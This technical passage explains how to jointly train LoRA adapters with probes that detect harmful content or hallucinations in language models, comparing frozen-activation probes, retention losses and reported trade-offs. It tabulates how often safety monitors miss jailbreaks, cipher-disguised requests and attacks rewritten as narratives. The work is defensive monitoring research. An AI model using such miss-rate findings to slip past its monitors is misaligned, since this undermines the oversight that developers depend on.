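In this example, $x_2$ is zero for every harmless token, so the adapter changes nothing on harmless text. A retention loss computed only on ordinary text therefore stays at its original value for every $s$, even when the output layer reads both coordinates. The model's output on harmful text could then change completely without increasing the loss. The model might refuse more often, comply more often, or produce nonsense.

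RR is meant to change how the model processes harmful text. A detector that should leave the model's output unchanged needs a retention loss on harmful text as well as harmless text, which makes the choice of loss more important. With KL divergence, the developer can use a harmful answer as retention text, because the loss only penalizes changes from the model's original probabilities at each token. The next-token loss on the same answer would train the model to write it, so a developer who prefers that loss would have to use a refusal as the target or apply the loss only to harmless text. An activation-distance loss on harmful text at the probe's layer works against the probe loss, which rewards separating harmful from harmless activations there.

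This concern also applies to hallucinations. As Ridder and colleagues write their objective, both losses apply to the same labelled responses, so the next-token loss also trains the model on responses that contain hallucinations. Hallucinations still became much rarer, which suggests that the detection loss can itself change what the model writes, and may even make it less like the text the next-token loss trains on.

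Ordinary text is also not enough to protect harmless conversations about sensitive subjects. A question about how a poison works shares many features with a harmful request, so an adapter that reacts to those features would change the answers to both. The exaggerated-refusal prompts in RR's retain set cover such cases. Zou and colleagues report that even a few examples in each set can change behaviour beyond the training data, but results generally improve when the examples match the domains the developer wants to disrupt or protect.

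### Where to put the probe and the adapters

A probe at a later layer can use more of the model's computation, and its loss can train more adapters, but fewer layers remain after it to compensate for the adapters' changes. With the probe at layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, only two layers follow it. Ridder and colleagues place their probe at block 18 of Qwen3-4B, halfway through the model, because earlier work had found that hallucinated and supported tokens are easiest to separate in the middle layers.

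They also measured how much this choice weakens hallucination detection. With both losses and the detector in the middle of the model, the token-level AUROC was 92.69%. It rose to 93.11% when they removed the language-modelling head and trained only for detection, and to 93.68% when they also moved the detector to the last layer. These gains are small, and the resulting models could no longer generate text. The comparison doesn't include a last-layer detector in a model that can still generate text.

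Obeso and colleagues tried a probe at the last layer of a model that still generated text, with a weak next-token retention loss, and noticed that the adapted model became more cautious. In one case, like the original model, it gave the wrong name for a referee, but it immediately added that it couldn't confirm the answer. They describe the evidence as anecdotal and saw the effect only with the probe at the last layer. This is probably because the model turns the last layer's activation directly into next-token scores, so a feature that marks an invented name can also influence the next word. If the same happened with harmfulness, the model might start to refuse more often without any training on refusals.

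Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, search automatically for the best layer to probe. They train probes at a few layers, measure their recall at a 10% false positive rate, and fit a statistical model that suggests which layer to try next. Their search also subtracts an estimate of the damage to the model's language ability, but they calculate this estimate from an assumed formula, and the language model stays frozen in their experiments. The best layer for probing a frozen model may not be the best one for joint training, because adapters can add information that a layer lacked.

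The rank of an adapter limits how many directions it can change in the output of one weight matrix. Rank one was enough in the example above because a single feature carried the label. Harmful content covers many topics and styles, so a model may need to combine several features to recognise it. Ridder and colleagues use rank 32 in all modules of every layer, with a scaling constant $\alpha$ of 16, which multiplies each adapter's contribution by 0.5. A higher rank can improve detection, but it also makes it easier for the adapters to memorise the training examples and change the model's text. Adapting more layers has a similar effect, because adapters in 30 layers can build up a change step by step even if each has a low rank.

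The detector can also be more complex than a linear probe. Ridder and colleagues use a three-layer neural network with hidden layers of 1,024 units and about 3.7 million parameters. A network like this can separate classes that a linear boundary cannot, so the adapters may not have to change the activations as much. But it is then harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from the adapters rather than the detector.

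### Labels for texts, spans and tokens

Most harmfulness datasets have one label for a whole prompt or response, but the two hallucination recipes label individual parts of an answer. Obeso and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each name, date or citation in an answer and mark whether it found support. Ridder and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare each answer with the supplied documents and mark the unsupported parts.

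The probe can learn where the problem is from labels like these, but they are expensive and imperfect. Obeso and colleagues paid about \$0.70 per annotated answer, or roughly \$15,000 for the 22,000 long answers in their main training set, while training took less than two hours on one GPU for Llama-3.1-8B. In a test with deliberately inserted errors, their annotation process caught 80.6% of the errors but also marked 15.8% of the unchanged entities as unsupported. Harm would be harder to locate than an invented date, which has a clear beginning and end, because dangerous instructions may consist of sentences that are each harmless on their own.

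Even an accurate span label can be wrong for most of the span's tokens. Obeso and colleagues give the example "born in 2002", where only the last token, "02", may be incorrect. Suppose the probe scores the four tokens 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The probe has found the error, yet the summed cross-entropy is 6.32, almost all of it from the three tokens that contain no mistake. If the loss uses only the highest score in the span, it is $-\ln 0.9 = 0.105$.

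Obeso and colleagues combine the two approaches:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{probe}} = (1-\omega)\sum_i a_i\,\mathrm{BCE}(y_i,p_i)+\omega\sum_S \mathrm{BCE}\!\left(y_S,\max_{i\in S}p_i\right)$$

BCE is the binary cross-entropy from above, $i$ runs over all tokens, and $S$ runs over the annotated spans. The weight $a_i$ is 10 for tokens inside a span and 1 for the rest, so that the far more numerous tokens outside the spans don't dominate the loss. The lower weight outside the spans also reduces the penalty when the probe correctly flags an error that the annotation missed.

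During training, $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1, shifting the weight from the per-token loss to the span-maximum loss. The maximum passes a gradient only to the highest-scoring token in each span, and early in training that token may be highest by chance. The per-token loss therefore first trains the probe to roughly identify which spans are wrong, and the span-maximum loss then lets it rely on the most informative tokens. For a span without an error, the span-maximum loss instead requires every token to score low.

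Liang and Wang use a softer version for their frozen-activation probes. They weight a span's tokens by a softmax, so several tokens can contribute to the span's score and receive a gradient.

The span-maximum loss needs a change before it can be used to train a harmfulness monitor. When $\omega$ reaches 1, tokens outside the annotated spans no longer affect the loss, so nothing keeps their scores low. This matters little if the developer only scores entities, as Obeso and colleagues do in their main tests. But a monitor that stops an answer when any token scores above a threshold would raise false alarms on such tokens. One solution is to treat each harmless response as one long span, so that a high score anywhere in it increases the loss. A harmful response can also be a single span if the dataset has only one label per response, but the probe then has to learn which part is harmful.

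### Whether to fit the probe first

Both hallucination recipes update the adapters and the detector at the same time. An alternative is to fit the probe on the original activations before training the adapters. The order could matter because the gradient $(p-y)\,w$ moves activations along $w$. If $w$ is random at the start, the adapters first move activations in a random direction, which can distort useful features before the probe has learned to use them. Fitting the probe first gives the adapters a more useful direction from the first step.

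But fitting the probe first can also stall training. In the two-feature example, the second coordinate of the frozen activation is always zero, so giving it weight doesn't help the probe. If that weight starts at zero, or a penalty on large weights shrinks it to zero, the adapter gets no gradient through the probe for changing the second coordinate. The coordinate then stays at zero, and so does the probe's weight on it. Starting with a small random weight on the second coordinate is enough to prevent this. Real activations are rarely exactly zero in any direction, so the problem would be less severe there, but a fitted probe's gradient still pushes the adapters mainly towards features the probe already uses.

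After this first stage, the probe should probably keep learning. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* describes a related experiment that used a harmfulness probe to make a model's answers less harmful, with a KL penalty to preserve its other behaviour. The starting models had no working refusal mechanism. With a fixed probe, the model stayed useful but still produced mostly harmful text. Its activations had moved across the probe's boundary, although they still encoded harm in a linearly readable form.

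That experiment trained the model to lower the probe's score, whereas a detector has to raise the score on harmful text and lower it on harmless text, so shifting all activations uniformly would not satisfy the detection loss. If the probe is fixed, the adapters could still learn changes that suit its boundary but do little to separate the classes in general. Updating the probe during training lets its boundary follow the activations as the adapters change them.

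## How much model performance does better detection cost?

Obeso and colleagues measured this trade-off most clearly, though their probes detect hallucinated entities rather than harmful content. On Llama-3.1-8B, training adapters with the probe raised the probe's AUROC from 0.854 to 0.894, but made the model clearly worse at writing and at answering exam questions. With a strong enough KL penalty, the model did as well as before on both tests, and the probe kept about 90% of its AUROC gain.

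### How the hallucination experiment worked

The experiment needed long answers with many checkable details. Obeso and colleagues started from LongFact, a set of 2,280 fact-seeking prompts, and wrote about ten times as many new ones. The new set, LongFact++, covers specialised topics, famous people, research citations and landmark court cases. Five open models answered the prompts: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-Small-24B. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web and labelled each entity in the answers, and each token took the label of its entity. Entities that Claude could neither confirm nor refute counted as hallucinated.

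Obeso and colleagues trained the detectors for the two Llama models on about 25,000 labelled answers from all five models. They trained each of the other three detectors on only 2,000 of its own model's answers. They then tested each detector on its own model's answers to the same 2,000 prompts.

In addition to the test with inserted errors, a person checked 50 entities without seeing Claude's labels and agreed with Claude on 84% of them. With so few cases, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. When Claude Opus 4 relabelled 224 test answers, AUROC rose slightly, from 0.910 to 0.923 for the 8B model and from 0.933 to 0.941 for the 70B model. The results therefore don't depend much on which of the two Claude models did the labelling, but both could make the same mistakes.

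In the test with inserted errors, Claude marked 15.8% of the correct entities as unsupported. If it did the same on real answers, and 30% of the entities in them were wrong, a detector that separated true from false perfectly would have an AUROC of only about 0.87 against Claude's labels. The jointly trained probes scored higher than that, so either Claude's labels are more accurate on real answers, or the probes have partly learned which correct entities Claude tends to mark as unsupported. Adapters could make a probe better at predicting Claude's mistakes as well as the model's own.

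### How much the adapters helped

Each cell in this table gives AUROC, followed by recall at a 10% false positive rate.

| Test set | 8B, linear probe | 8B, with adapters | 70B, linear probe | 70B, with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.854 / 0.588 | 0.894 / 0.680 | 0.867 / 0.645 | 0.905 / 0.723 |
| LongFact++ | 0.868 / 0.621 | 0.904 / 0.705 | 0.894 / 0.697 | 0.927 / 0.779 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 0.856 / 0.584 | 0.896 / 0.680 | 0.873 / 0.648 | 0.906 / 0.712 |
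| TriviaQA (short trivia answers) | 0.918 / 0.765 | 0.965 / 0.906 | 0.948 / 0.859 | 0.983 / 0.949 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 0.845 / 0.574 | 0.885 / 0.691 | 0.864 / 0.688 | 0.875 / 0.648 |

The 70B model's score on LongFact rose from 0.867 to 0.905, which means the detector ranks 29% fewer pairs of entities in the wrong order. The other three models gained between 0.04 and 0.06. Training included no HealthBench or MATH examples. The gain on HealthBench was about as large as on LongFact, so the adapters had not simply memorised the topics of the training prompts. But HealthBench differs mainly in subject, since the same models wrote the answers and the same process labelled them.

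MATH is the exception. The 70B model's AUROC rose by only 0.011, and its recall at a 10% false positive rate fell from 0.688 to 0.648. The test has 500 problems, and recall counts only those the model got wrong, so the drop is at most 20 answers and probably far fewer. Still, MATH is the test most like a harmfulness monitor. Mathematical answers have no entities to score, so Obeso and colleagues took the highest score anywhere in the response. A single token can cause a false alarm, and their training loss does little to prevent this.

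### What the gain cost Llama-3.1-8B

Obeso and colleagues measured the full trade-off only on this model. They calculated KL divergence on the original model's answers to 750 Arena-Hard-Auto prompts and used GPT-4.1 to judge the win rates.

| Detector and retention loss | AUROC on LongFact | KL divergence | Win rate against original (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, model unchanged | 0.8535 | 0 | 50.0 | 70.9 |
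| Adapters, no retention loss | 0.8938 | 0.1048 | 35.9 | 63.4 |
| Adapters, next-token loss, weight 0.01 | 0.8938 | 0.0502 | 34.4 | 67.4 |
| Adapters, next-token loss, weight 0.5 | 0.8880 | 0.0610 | 47.2 | 72.1 |
| Adapters, KL penalty, weight 0.01 | 0.8939 | 0.0506 | 32.5 | 67.6 |
| Adapters, KL penalty, weight 0.5 | 0.8898 | 0.0046 | 52.8 | 71.2 |

Without a retention loss, the model lost 7.5 points on MMLU and nearly two-thirds of its comparisons with the original. A KL weight of 0.5 removed both losses. The share of the detection gain that remained is

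$$\frac{0.8898-0.8535}{0.8938-0.8535} = \frac{0.0363}{0.0403} \approx 0.90$$

This calculation uses AUROC. The trade-off results don't include recall at a fixed false positive rate, so the share that remains at a strict threshold could be higher or lower.

Obeso and colleagues trained the adapters in the earlier table of detection results with their usual setting, the next-token loss with a weight of 0.01. On the 8B model, this setting gave a win rate of 34.4%. They report no capability scores for the 70B model, so its AUROC of 0.905 may have come with a similar loss of quality.

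### Why a weight of 0.01 was too small

A KL weight of 0.01 halved the divergence and recovered about four points on MMLU, but did not improve the win rate. The penalty is weaker than its weight suggests, because the probe loss is a sum over tokens and the KL divergence is an average. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, each token's probe loss has a weight of 0.99 early in training, while each token's KL divergence has a weight of 0.01/1,000, a ratio of 99,000 to one. A weight of 0.5 was enough to protect the model, even though the ratio is still 1,000 to one. Presumably, many of the changes that help the probe have little effect on the next token, so even a weak penalty can steer the adapters towards them.

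The win rates, in percent, show how the two retention losses behave as the weight increases:

| Weight on the retention loss | Next-token loss | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 34.4 | 32.5 |
| 0.05 | 39.0 | 39.7 |
| 0.10 | 43.3 | 45.3 |
| 0.20 | 42.0 | 44.7 |
| 0.50 | 47.2 | 52.8 |
| 0.90 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| 0.99 | 50.4 | 52.4 |
| 0.999 | 48.7 | 48.9 |
| 0.9999 | 48.2 | 46.3 |

At a KL weight of 0.9999, the adapted model should be almost the same as the original and win about half of the comparisons. Its measured win rate was 46.3%, with a 90% interval of 44.3% to 48.8%. Obeso and colleagues calculated these intervals by resampling the judge's verdicts, so the intervals leave out variation between training runs. Differences of three or four points are therefore hard to interpret, and the 52.8% at a weight of 0.5 is not good evidence that the adapters improved the model. The drop to about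 35% is much too large to be noise of this kind.

### Why the next-token loss was less predictable

Raising the weight on the KL penalty steadily reduced divergence and slightly reduced AUROC. Raising the weight on the next-token loss sometimes increased divergence, which Obeso and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

The way the training text was generated probably contributed. Answers were sampled at a temperature of 0.1, where a model almost always picks its most likely token. Suppose the original model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The first token then appears in the training text nearly every time, so minimizing the next-token loss makes the adapted model more certain of it. If the probabilities move to 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, that loss falls from 0.36 to 0.05, while the KL divergence rises from 0 to 0.20. About 60% of the training answers for Llama-3.1-8B also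 came from the other four models, so it was trained to imitate them.

A model that moves further from the original isn't always worse. The model trained with a weight of 0.5 on the next-token loss had a higher KL divergence than the one trained with a KL weight of 0.01, yet it won 47.2% of comparisons, compared with 32.5% for the other. KL divergence includes every change in the probabilities, whether it makes the text better, worse or only different. A developer who wants to keep the original behaviour should use KL divergence as the penalty, but has to test the quality of the text separately.

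A small average divergence per token can also add up over a long answer. If the divergence were also 0.0046 per token on the adapted model's own text, it would total 2.3 over a 500-token answer. A typical answer would then be about ten times as likely under the adapted model as under the original. Without a retention loss, the total would be about 52. Even with a retention loss, the adapted model may therefore word its answers differently, although GPT-4.1 did not rate them worse.

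### Changes in behaviour that the tests can miss

The caution that Obeso and colleagues noticed with the probe at the last layer also appeared in medical answers. When asked about collagen for arthritis, the original Llama-3.1-8B cited several studies in full. The adapted model also cited studies, but wrote in its reference list that it could not find them. When asked to plan treatment for a woman with mania after childbirth, the adapted Llama-3.3-70B gave less detail than the original but was more careful about lithium and breastfeeding.

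These are a few selected examples. The low win rates in the tables come from a probe at layer 30, where Obeso and colleagues saw no such caution, so caution doesn't explain those rates.

The experiment did not test whether the adapted model refuses more harmless requests. It also did not test long conversations, where small changes in early replies affect later ones, or tool use, where one wrong character can make a command fail. All five models date from 2024 or January 2025, and none writes out long reasoning before it answers. The trade-off could differ for a current model that reasons over thousands of tokens.

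### What it costs to act on the score

A detector that leaves the model's text unchanged still lowers performance when it stops correct answers. Obeso and colleagues measured this effect on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, using probes trained at a KL weight of 0.5. The system stopped and declined to answer if any token scored above a threshold.

Without the detector stopping any answers, Llama-3.3-70B attempted 76.1% of the questions and got 27.9% of those right, or about 21 right answers and 55 wrong ones per 100 questions. With a detector threshold of 0.5, it attempted 19.1% and got 50.4% of those right, or about 10 right answers and 9 wrong ones. The detector stopped 83% of the wrong answers but also 55% of the right ones, which Obeso and colleagues consider impractical for real use. This loss of right answers is much larger than any effect the adapters had on MMLU scores,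 so for this task the detector's accuracy is a bigger problem than the damage to the model.

### Can a better frozen-activation probe do as well?

If a larger or better-tuned probe could match joint training, there would be no reason to risk changing the model. Liang and Wang report that a small neural network on the frozen activations of Qwen2.5-7B reaches an AUROC of 0.953 on LongFact, compared with 0.902 for a linear probe.

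Their evidence is weak because several results don't make sense together. The accuracy figures match the AUROC figures to four decimal places in all eight rows, although the two measure different things. Removing the KL term from their loss supposedly lowers AUROC by 0.023, but with a frozen model that term is always zero, so removing it should change nothing. On HealthBench, the linear probe has the higher AUROC, 0.965 against 0.955. They also did not test the language model's capability.

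*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compared linear and neural-network probes on 12 combinations of models and datasets, and their AUROCs never differed by more than 0.01. So a more complex probe on the same activations doesn't seem to provide the 0.04 increase that Obeso and colleagues got from adapters.

Better tuning of a linear probe might provide some of the adapters' gain. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) attributes a rise from 0.935 to 0.957 in a logistic-regression probe, a kind of linear probe, to stronger regularisation. That rise is over half the size of the adapters' gain, though on different data. A comparison between adapters and a linear probe is only fair if the linear probe is tuned as carefully as the adapters.

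Adapters also seem to need the detection loss to be useful. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning with adapters had no consistent effect on how well linear probes detected hallucinations. Obeso and colleagues instead used adapters to train the model to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a sentence it had written contained a hallucination. This was only marginally better than asking the unadapted model, which had an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.68 on long answers.

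Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, provide separate evidence that joint training can help. They trained adapters and a linear head to predict, before the model answers, whether it will be right, and this scored higher than training the head alone. But on Qwen2.5-7B, the average AUROC fell from 0.862 with about 560,000 correctness labels to 0.734 with 1,000. First training the detector to predict how consistently the model answers a question, which needs no correctness labels, raised the AUROC with 1,000 labels to 0.844. Ni and colleagues used no retention loss and did not measure how the adapters affect the model's answers. Their labels describe the original model's answers, so if a developer merged the adapters into the model, the predictions could be wrong for the merged model.

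Nobody seems to have published a replication of the trade-off. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses the LongFact++ prompts to train attention-based probes on Gemma-3-12B, but for a different purpose. In *Feature probes*, Kwieciński shares unfinished code that extends the experiment to another model, Apertus-8B, but gives no results.

### Detecting hallucinations in another model's text

Obeso and colleagues also tested each jointly trained probe on the other four models' answers. The AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the probe's AUROC on its own model's answers. A developer could therefore adapt one model as a detector and leave the model that writes the text unchanged. This avoids any damage to the text but requires a separate pass through the detector.

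Larger models made better detectors, though they also had more adapter parameters. All the detectors did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because small models lack the information needed to classify an obscure detail as correct. A detector built on Mistral-Small-24B did about as well when Obeso and colleagues trained it on labelled answers from Llama-3.1-8B as when they used Mistral's own, with differences of at most 0.02. A developer may therefore not have to pay for new labels for every model.

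### Should the result carry over to harmful content?

We might expect a similar trade-off because the KL penalty works the same way whatever the probe detects. Harmfulness may also be easier to detect than hallucination. Recognising a wrong date depends on facts the model may not have, while instructions for making a weapon are usually recognisable from the text itself. If so, the adapters might need to change the activations less.

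But if harmfulness is easier to detect, a probe trained on the frozen model's activations may already do well. The adapters could then improve detection less while damaging the model just as much.

Training an adapter to detect harmful content could also interfere more with the model's own behaviour. A model trained to refuse harmful requests already uses information about harm to choose its first words, so an adapter that strengthens this signal could easily change when the model refuses.

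People also try to evade harmfulness detectors, whereas the prompts in the hallucination experiment were not written to evade detection. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and Brzozowski (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found that much of the leading hallucination detectors' performance on one dataset came from a spurious correlation, and that all the methods they examined performed close to chance out of distribution. A jailbreak can differ from the training examples much more than a medical question differs from a legal one, so the gain on HealthBench is weak evidence of how the adapters would handle attacks.

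The protection for ordinary text therefore seems more likely to carry over than the size of the detection gain. That gain could also be quite different at the low false positive rates a chat service needs.

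## Does joint training detect harmful content better than a frozen-activation probe?

No published experiment seems to compare the two methods fairly on harmful content. In the closest one, a detector with a retrained layer clearly beat linear probes, but that may have been because the detector was more powerful, not because the model's activations had changed. Later probes on frozen activations have done about as well as fine-tuned classifiers, so a linear probe is now too weak a baseline for joint training.

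### What a fair test needs

A fair test would use the same model, labelled training text, and rule for combining token scores for both detectors. It would also include the strongest frozen-activation probes: attention probes (which learn how much weight to give each token), MLP probes, and probes that take the highest moving average of the token scores. Without them, readers could credit the adapters for a gain that a better probe would have achieved on frozen activations.

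Tuning effort is harder to equalise. A developer can compute the frozen model's activations once, store them, and train hundreds of probes on them. Joint training changes the activations with every update, so each trial has to run the language model over the training set again, which takes far more compute. A comparison can therefore give both methods the same number of trials or the same compute, but not both. Each method also needs several runs with different random seeds. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, cite simulations in which comparisons with one run per method missed three out of four real improvements.

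The test examples should come from different sources than the training examples and include enough harmless ones to measure a low false positive rate. A detector with a true false positive rate of 0.1% raises an average of one false alarm per 1,000 harmless prompts, so a test with 1,000 of them can't distinguish it from a detector with twice that rate. Even a test that meets all these conditions measures accuracy on fixed examples, not robustness to people who try to evade the detector.

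No published test of harmfulness detection seems to meet all the conditions. Roger briefly tried a LoRA-based classifier but reported no scores, and the hallucination experiment was on a different task.

### Retraining the last layers on a branch

The study of low-compute detectors by Cunningham and colleagues comes closest to answering this question. They trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for information about building biological weapons. Some prompts were in other languages, in ciphers or inside jailbreak templates. For harmful test prompts, they used about 4,000 built from a fixed set of dangerous questions, some disguised in ways that were not in the training data. Another 2,500 were prompts that red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, had used to get a harmful answer from a model.

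The evaluation measured detection by log-space AUROC, which emphasises low false positive rates, and compared each detector with separate classifiers of different sizes. Compute is given as a percentage of what the main model uses. The compute figures for the moving-average and mean probes and for the retrained layer are illustrative.

| Detector | Cost | Detection performance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean over tokens | 0.1% | Below a separate classifier that costs 0.6% |
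| Linear probe, highest moving average | 0.1% | Between separate classifiers that cost 2% and 9% |
| Linear probe on the last token of an added question | 3% | Between separate classifiers that cost 2% and 9% |
| One retrained layer, with an added question | 4.25% | About level with a separate classifier that costs 25% |

Cunningham and colleagues fully retrained a copy of the model's last layer, without using adapters, to complete the added question with "harmful" or "not". The original last layer still produces the text, so they needed no retention loss. They avoided training the main model because this could have side effects on its performance, make it harder to patch, and complicate its training.

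The last two rows of the table are the closest comparison between a frozen-activation probe and a detector with trained weights inside the model, since both use an added question. But a single retrained layer takes the frozen model's activations as input, so it is in effect a very large frozen-activation probe that starts from an existing layer's weights. Its better result suggests that a linear probe is too simple for this task, and doesn't show that the activations themselves need to change.

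Retraining more layers changes the activations that reach the last one, so it is closer to joint training. Cunningham and colleagues tried 2, 4, 8 and 16 layers and found no clear trend, and any improvement was within the variation between runs. This is some evidence that changing the activations adds little once the detector is powerful enough, but it isn't conclusive. The best learning rate depended strongly on the number of retrained layers, and they scaled it by a rule based on smaller experiments, so a poorly chosen rate could have hidden an improvement.

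The study used only linear probes on frozen activations, so it doesn't show how much an attention or MLP probe would have narrowed the gap with joint training.

The partly retrained detectors fitted the training data much worse than fully trained classifiers with the same test score. Cunningham and colleagues think the larger underlying model helps the detectors generalise to unfamiliar prompts, an advantage that doesn't show up on data like the training set. A developer who compared detectors by their loss on held-out training data would have underrated the partly retrained ones, and the same could happen when comparing joint training with frozen-activation probes.

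### How good frozen-activation probes have become

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues revisited linear probes, using an improved loss and activations from every layer. On a fixed set of jailbreaks about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, these probes were about as robust as fine-tuned classifiers when every detector's threshold was set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Performance fell when the probes used fewer layers. The researchers estimate that an all-layer probe on a large model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

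The low false positive rate and stronger probe make this a better test than the earlier one. It still has no jointly trained probe, but it shows that a better probe can remove much of fine-tuning's advantage over a simple linear probe.

Kramár and colleagues provide the most detailed baseline. They trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. All their test sets differ from the training data, and some contain prompts of up to about a million tokens, although they trained most of the probes only on short prompts. The probe they selected passes each activation through a small neural network, computes attention-weighted averages over windows of ten tokens, and takes the highest average.

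The table gives error rates in percent. The last column is a weighted average over nine test sets, in which a false alarm on ordinary text counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

| Detector | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | False alarms, long ordinary prompts | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Attacks rewritten as narratives missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
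| Linear probe, mean | 1.05 | 0.5 | 99.13 | 70.48 | 47.56 | 6.18 |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.01 | 13.55 | 1.73 | 2.95 | 14.15 | 8.63 |
| Attention probe | 0.3 | 0.0 | 87.88 | 2.40 | 43.39 | 3.53 |
| Selected probe | 0.7 | 1.23 | 3.03 | 2.41 | 42.46 | 2.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompted | 0.7 | 0.2 | 55.41 | 10.64 | 41.76 | 3.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.06 | 8.74 | 20.65 | 2.04 |

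On the same frozen model, the mean probe missed nearly every long attack and 70% of known jailbreaks, while the selected probe missed 3% of the long attacks and 2% of the jailbreaks. If jointly trained adapters had only matched the selected probe but been compared with the mean probe alone, the improvement would have looked like strong evidence for joint training. The moving-average probe, which did well in the biological weapons study, caught most attacks here but also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The best baseline for one kind of harm can therefore be a poor baseline for another.

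The selected probe still missed 42% of the attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as narratives and 26% of those spread over several turns. Joint training might help most with these attacks if the information needed to recognise them is weak or missing at the layer the probe reads, but nobody seems to have tested this.

Kramár and colleagues trained each kind of probe with 100 random seeds and kept the one that did best on validation data. Compared with a typical seed, this lowered the weighted error by 0.8 percentage points on average and by 0.3 at the median. Changing the kind of probe made a larger difference. With typical seeds, the error was 6.4% for the mean linear probe and 2.5% for the best design. An automated search also found a design with an error of 2.53%. Training so many probes was practical because the activations stayed fixed. But training an attention probe on long prompts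 took 22 times the computing resources of training on short ones, because the stored activations no longer fitted in memory. Joint training on long prompts would also have to run gradients through the language model.

A frozen-activation probe can also pass uncertain cases to a stronger detector. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars were wide. For detecting content related to biological weapons, Cunningham and colleagues found that using a moving-average probe or a single retrained layer as the first stage cut the compute needed for a large classifier more than tenfold, with little loss of performance. These two-stage systems are also worth comparing with joint training, since they leave the model's generated text unchanged.

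### Why more trainable parameters can hurt

Adapters can only learn from examples that the probe still misclassifies or classifies with low confidence, because the gradient shrinks as the score approaches the label. If a linear probe already separates the training examples, joint training can do little more than make the scores more extreme, and it may do this by amplifying whichever feature is easiest to use.

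Harmfulness labels seem easy to fit. In *Learning to Stay Safe*, Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) trained linear probes on activations taken just before the model began to answer, using five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. AUROC was above 0.9 for every model family, and about 0.9 even for probes on early layers, where a model has done little processing.

Maruyama and Pace found a likely reason in OLMo 3 7B, a language model with public checkpoints from throughout its training. They compared seven categories of harmful prompts from one dataset, BeaverTails, with ordinary instructions from another, Alpaca. Their probe was the difference between the average harmful activation and the average harmless one. It reached an AUROC of about 0.9 at the earliest checkpoints, before the model could have learned what harm is. Even an untrained network gives different words different vectors, so the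 probe could separate the two sets by their vocabulary.

To test this explanation, Maruyama and Pace had a language model reword the test prompts without changing their meaning. On the reworded prompts, AUROC fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 at the early checkpoints but was high by the end of training. This suggests that the finished model represents something more general than particular words, although a probe trained on the original prompts might not use it. The result comes from an informal post that the site's automated screening rejected, so it needs replication.

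*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) checks for this kind of shortcut more directly. A probe at layer 8 separated harmful from harmless prompts in the same benchmark with an AUROC of only 0.643, but it separated two harmless datasets with an AUROC of 0.866, so it had mostly learned to recognise the source or topic of the text. A probe at layer 16 was much better at detecting harmful prompts, with an AUROC of 0.933, but it still separated the two harmless datasets with an AUROC of 0.792. At its chosen threshold, the layer 16 probe flagged 1.8% of the text used to set that threshold and 26% of the harmless prompts in the benchmark.

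Adapters could make either kind of probe better or worse. They could strengthen a general representation of harm that is weak in the frozen layer, or strengthen features that only distinguish the two datasets. Both changes reduce the training loss, so distinguishing them requires testing on other data.

Kumar and colleagues, in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022), also describe a problem that doesn't depend on shortcuts. They argue that fine-tuning can damage features that were already good, because it changes the features only for the kinds of input in the training data, while the classifier on top of them changes for every input.

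Here is a simplified version of the argument. Let $x_1$ be 1 for harmful text in plain language and $x_2$ be 1 for harmful text in a cipher. The pretrained layer recognises both equally well:

$$h = b_1x_1+b_2x_2,\qquad b_1=b_2=1$$

The detector's score is $wh$, and $w$ starts at 0.2. The harmful training examples are all in plain language, and their target score is 1. If the layer is frozen, training raises $w$ to 1, and harmful text in a cipher then also scores 1.

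If the layer and the detector train together, both $b_1$ and $w$ rise until their product is 1. With small gradient steps on the squared error, they end at about $b_1=1.26$ and $w=0.79$. No training example contained a cipher, so $b_2$ stays at 1 and harmful text in a cipher now scores only 0.79. Training has fitted the plain examples perfectly but made the detector worse on ciphers. With an adapter, the layer's response to ciphers can also shift slightly in an arbitrary direction, because the adapter's matrix $A$ is initialized randomly.

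On ten image-classification datasets with a shift between training and test data, Kumar and colleagues found that full fine-tuning was on average 2 percentage points more accurate than a linear probe on familiar data but 7 points less accurate on shifted data. Fitting the linear probe first and then fine-tuning the whole model was 1 point more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on familiar data and 10 points more accurate on shifted data. If the probe were fitted first in the example above, $w$ would already be 1 when joint training began, so there would be no error to correct and nothing would change.

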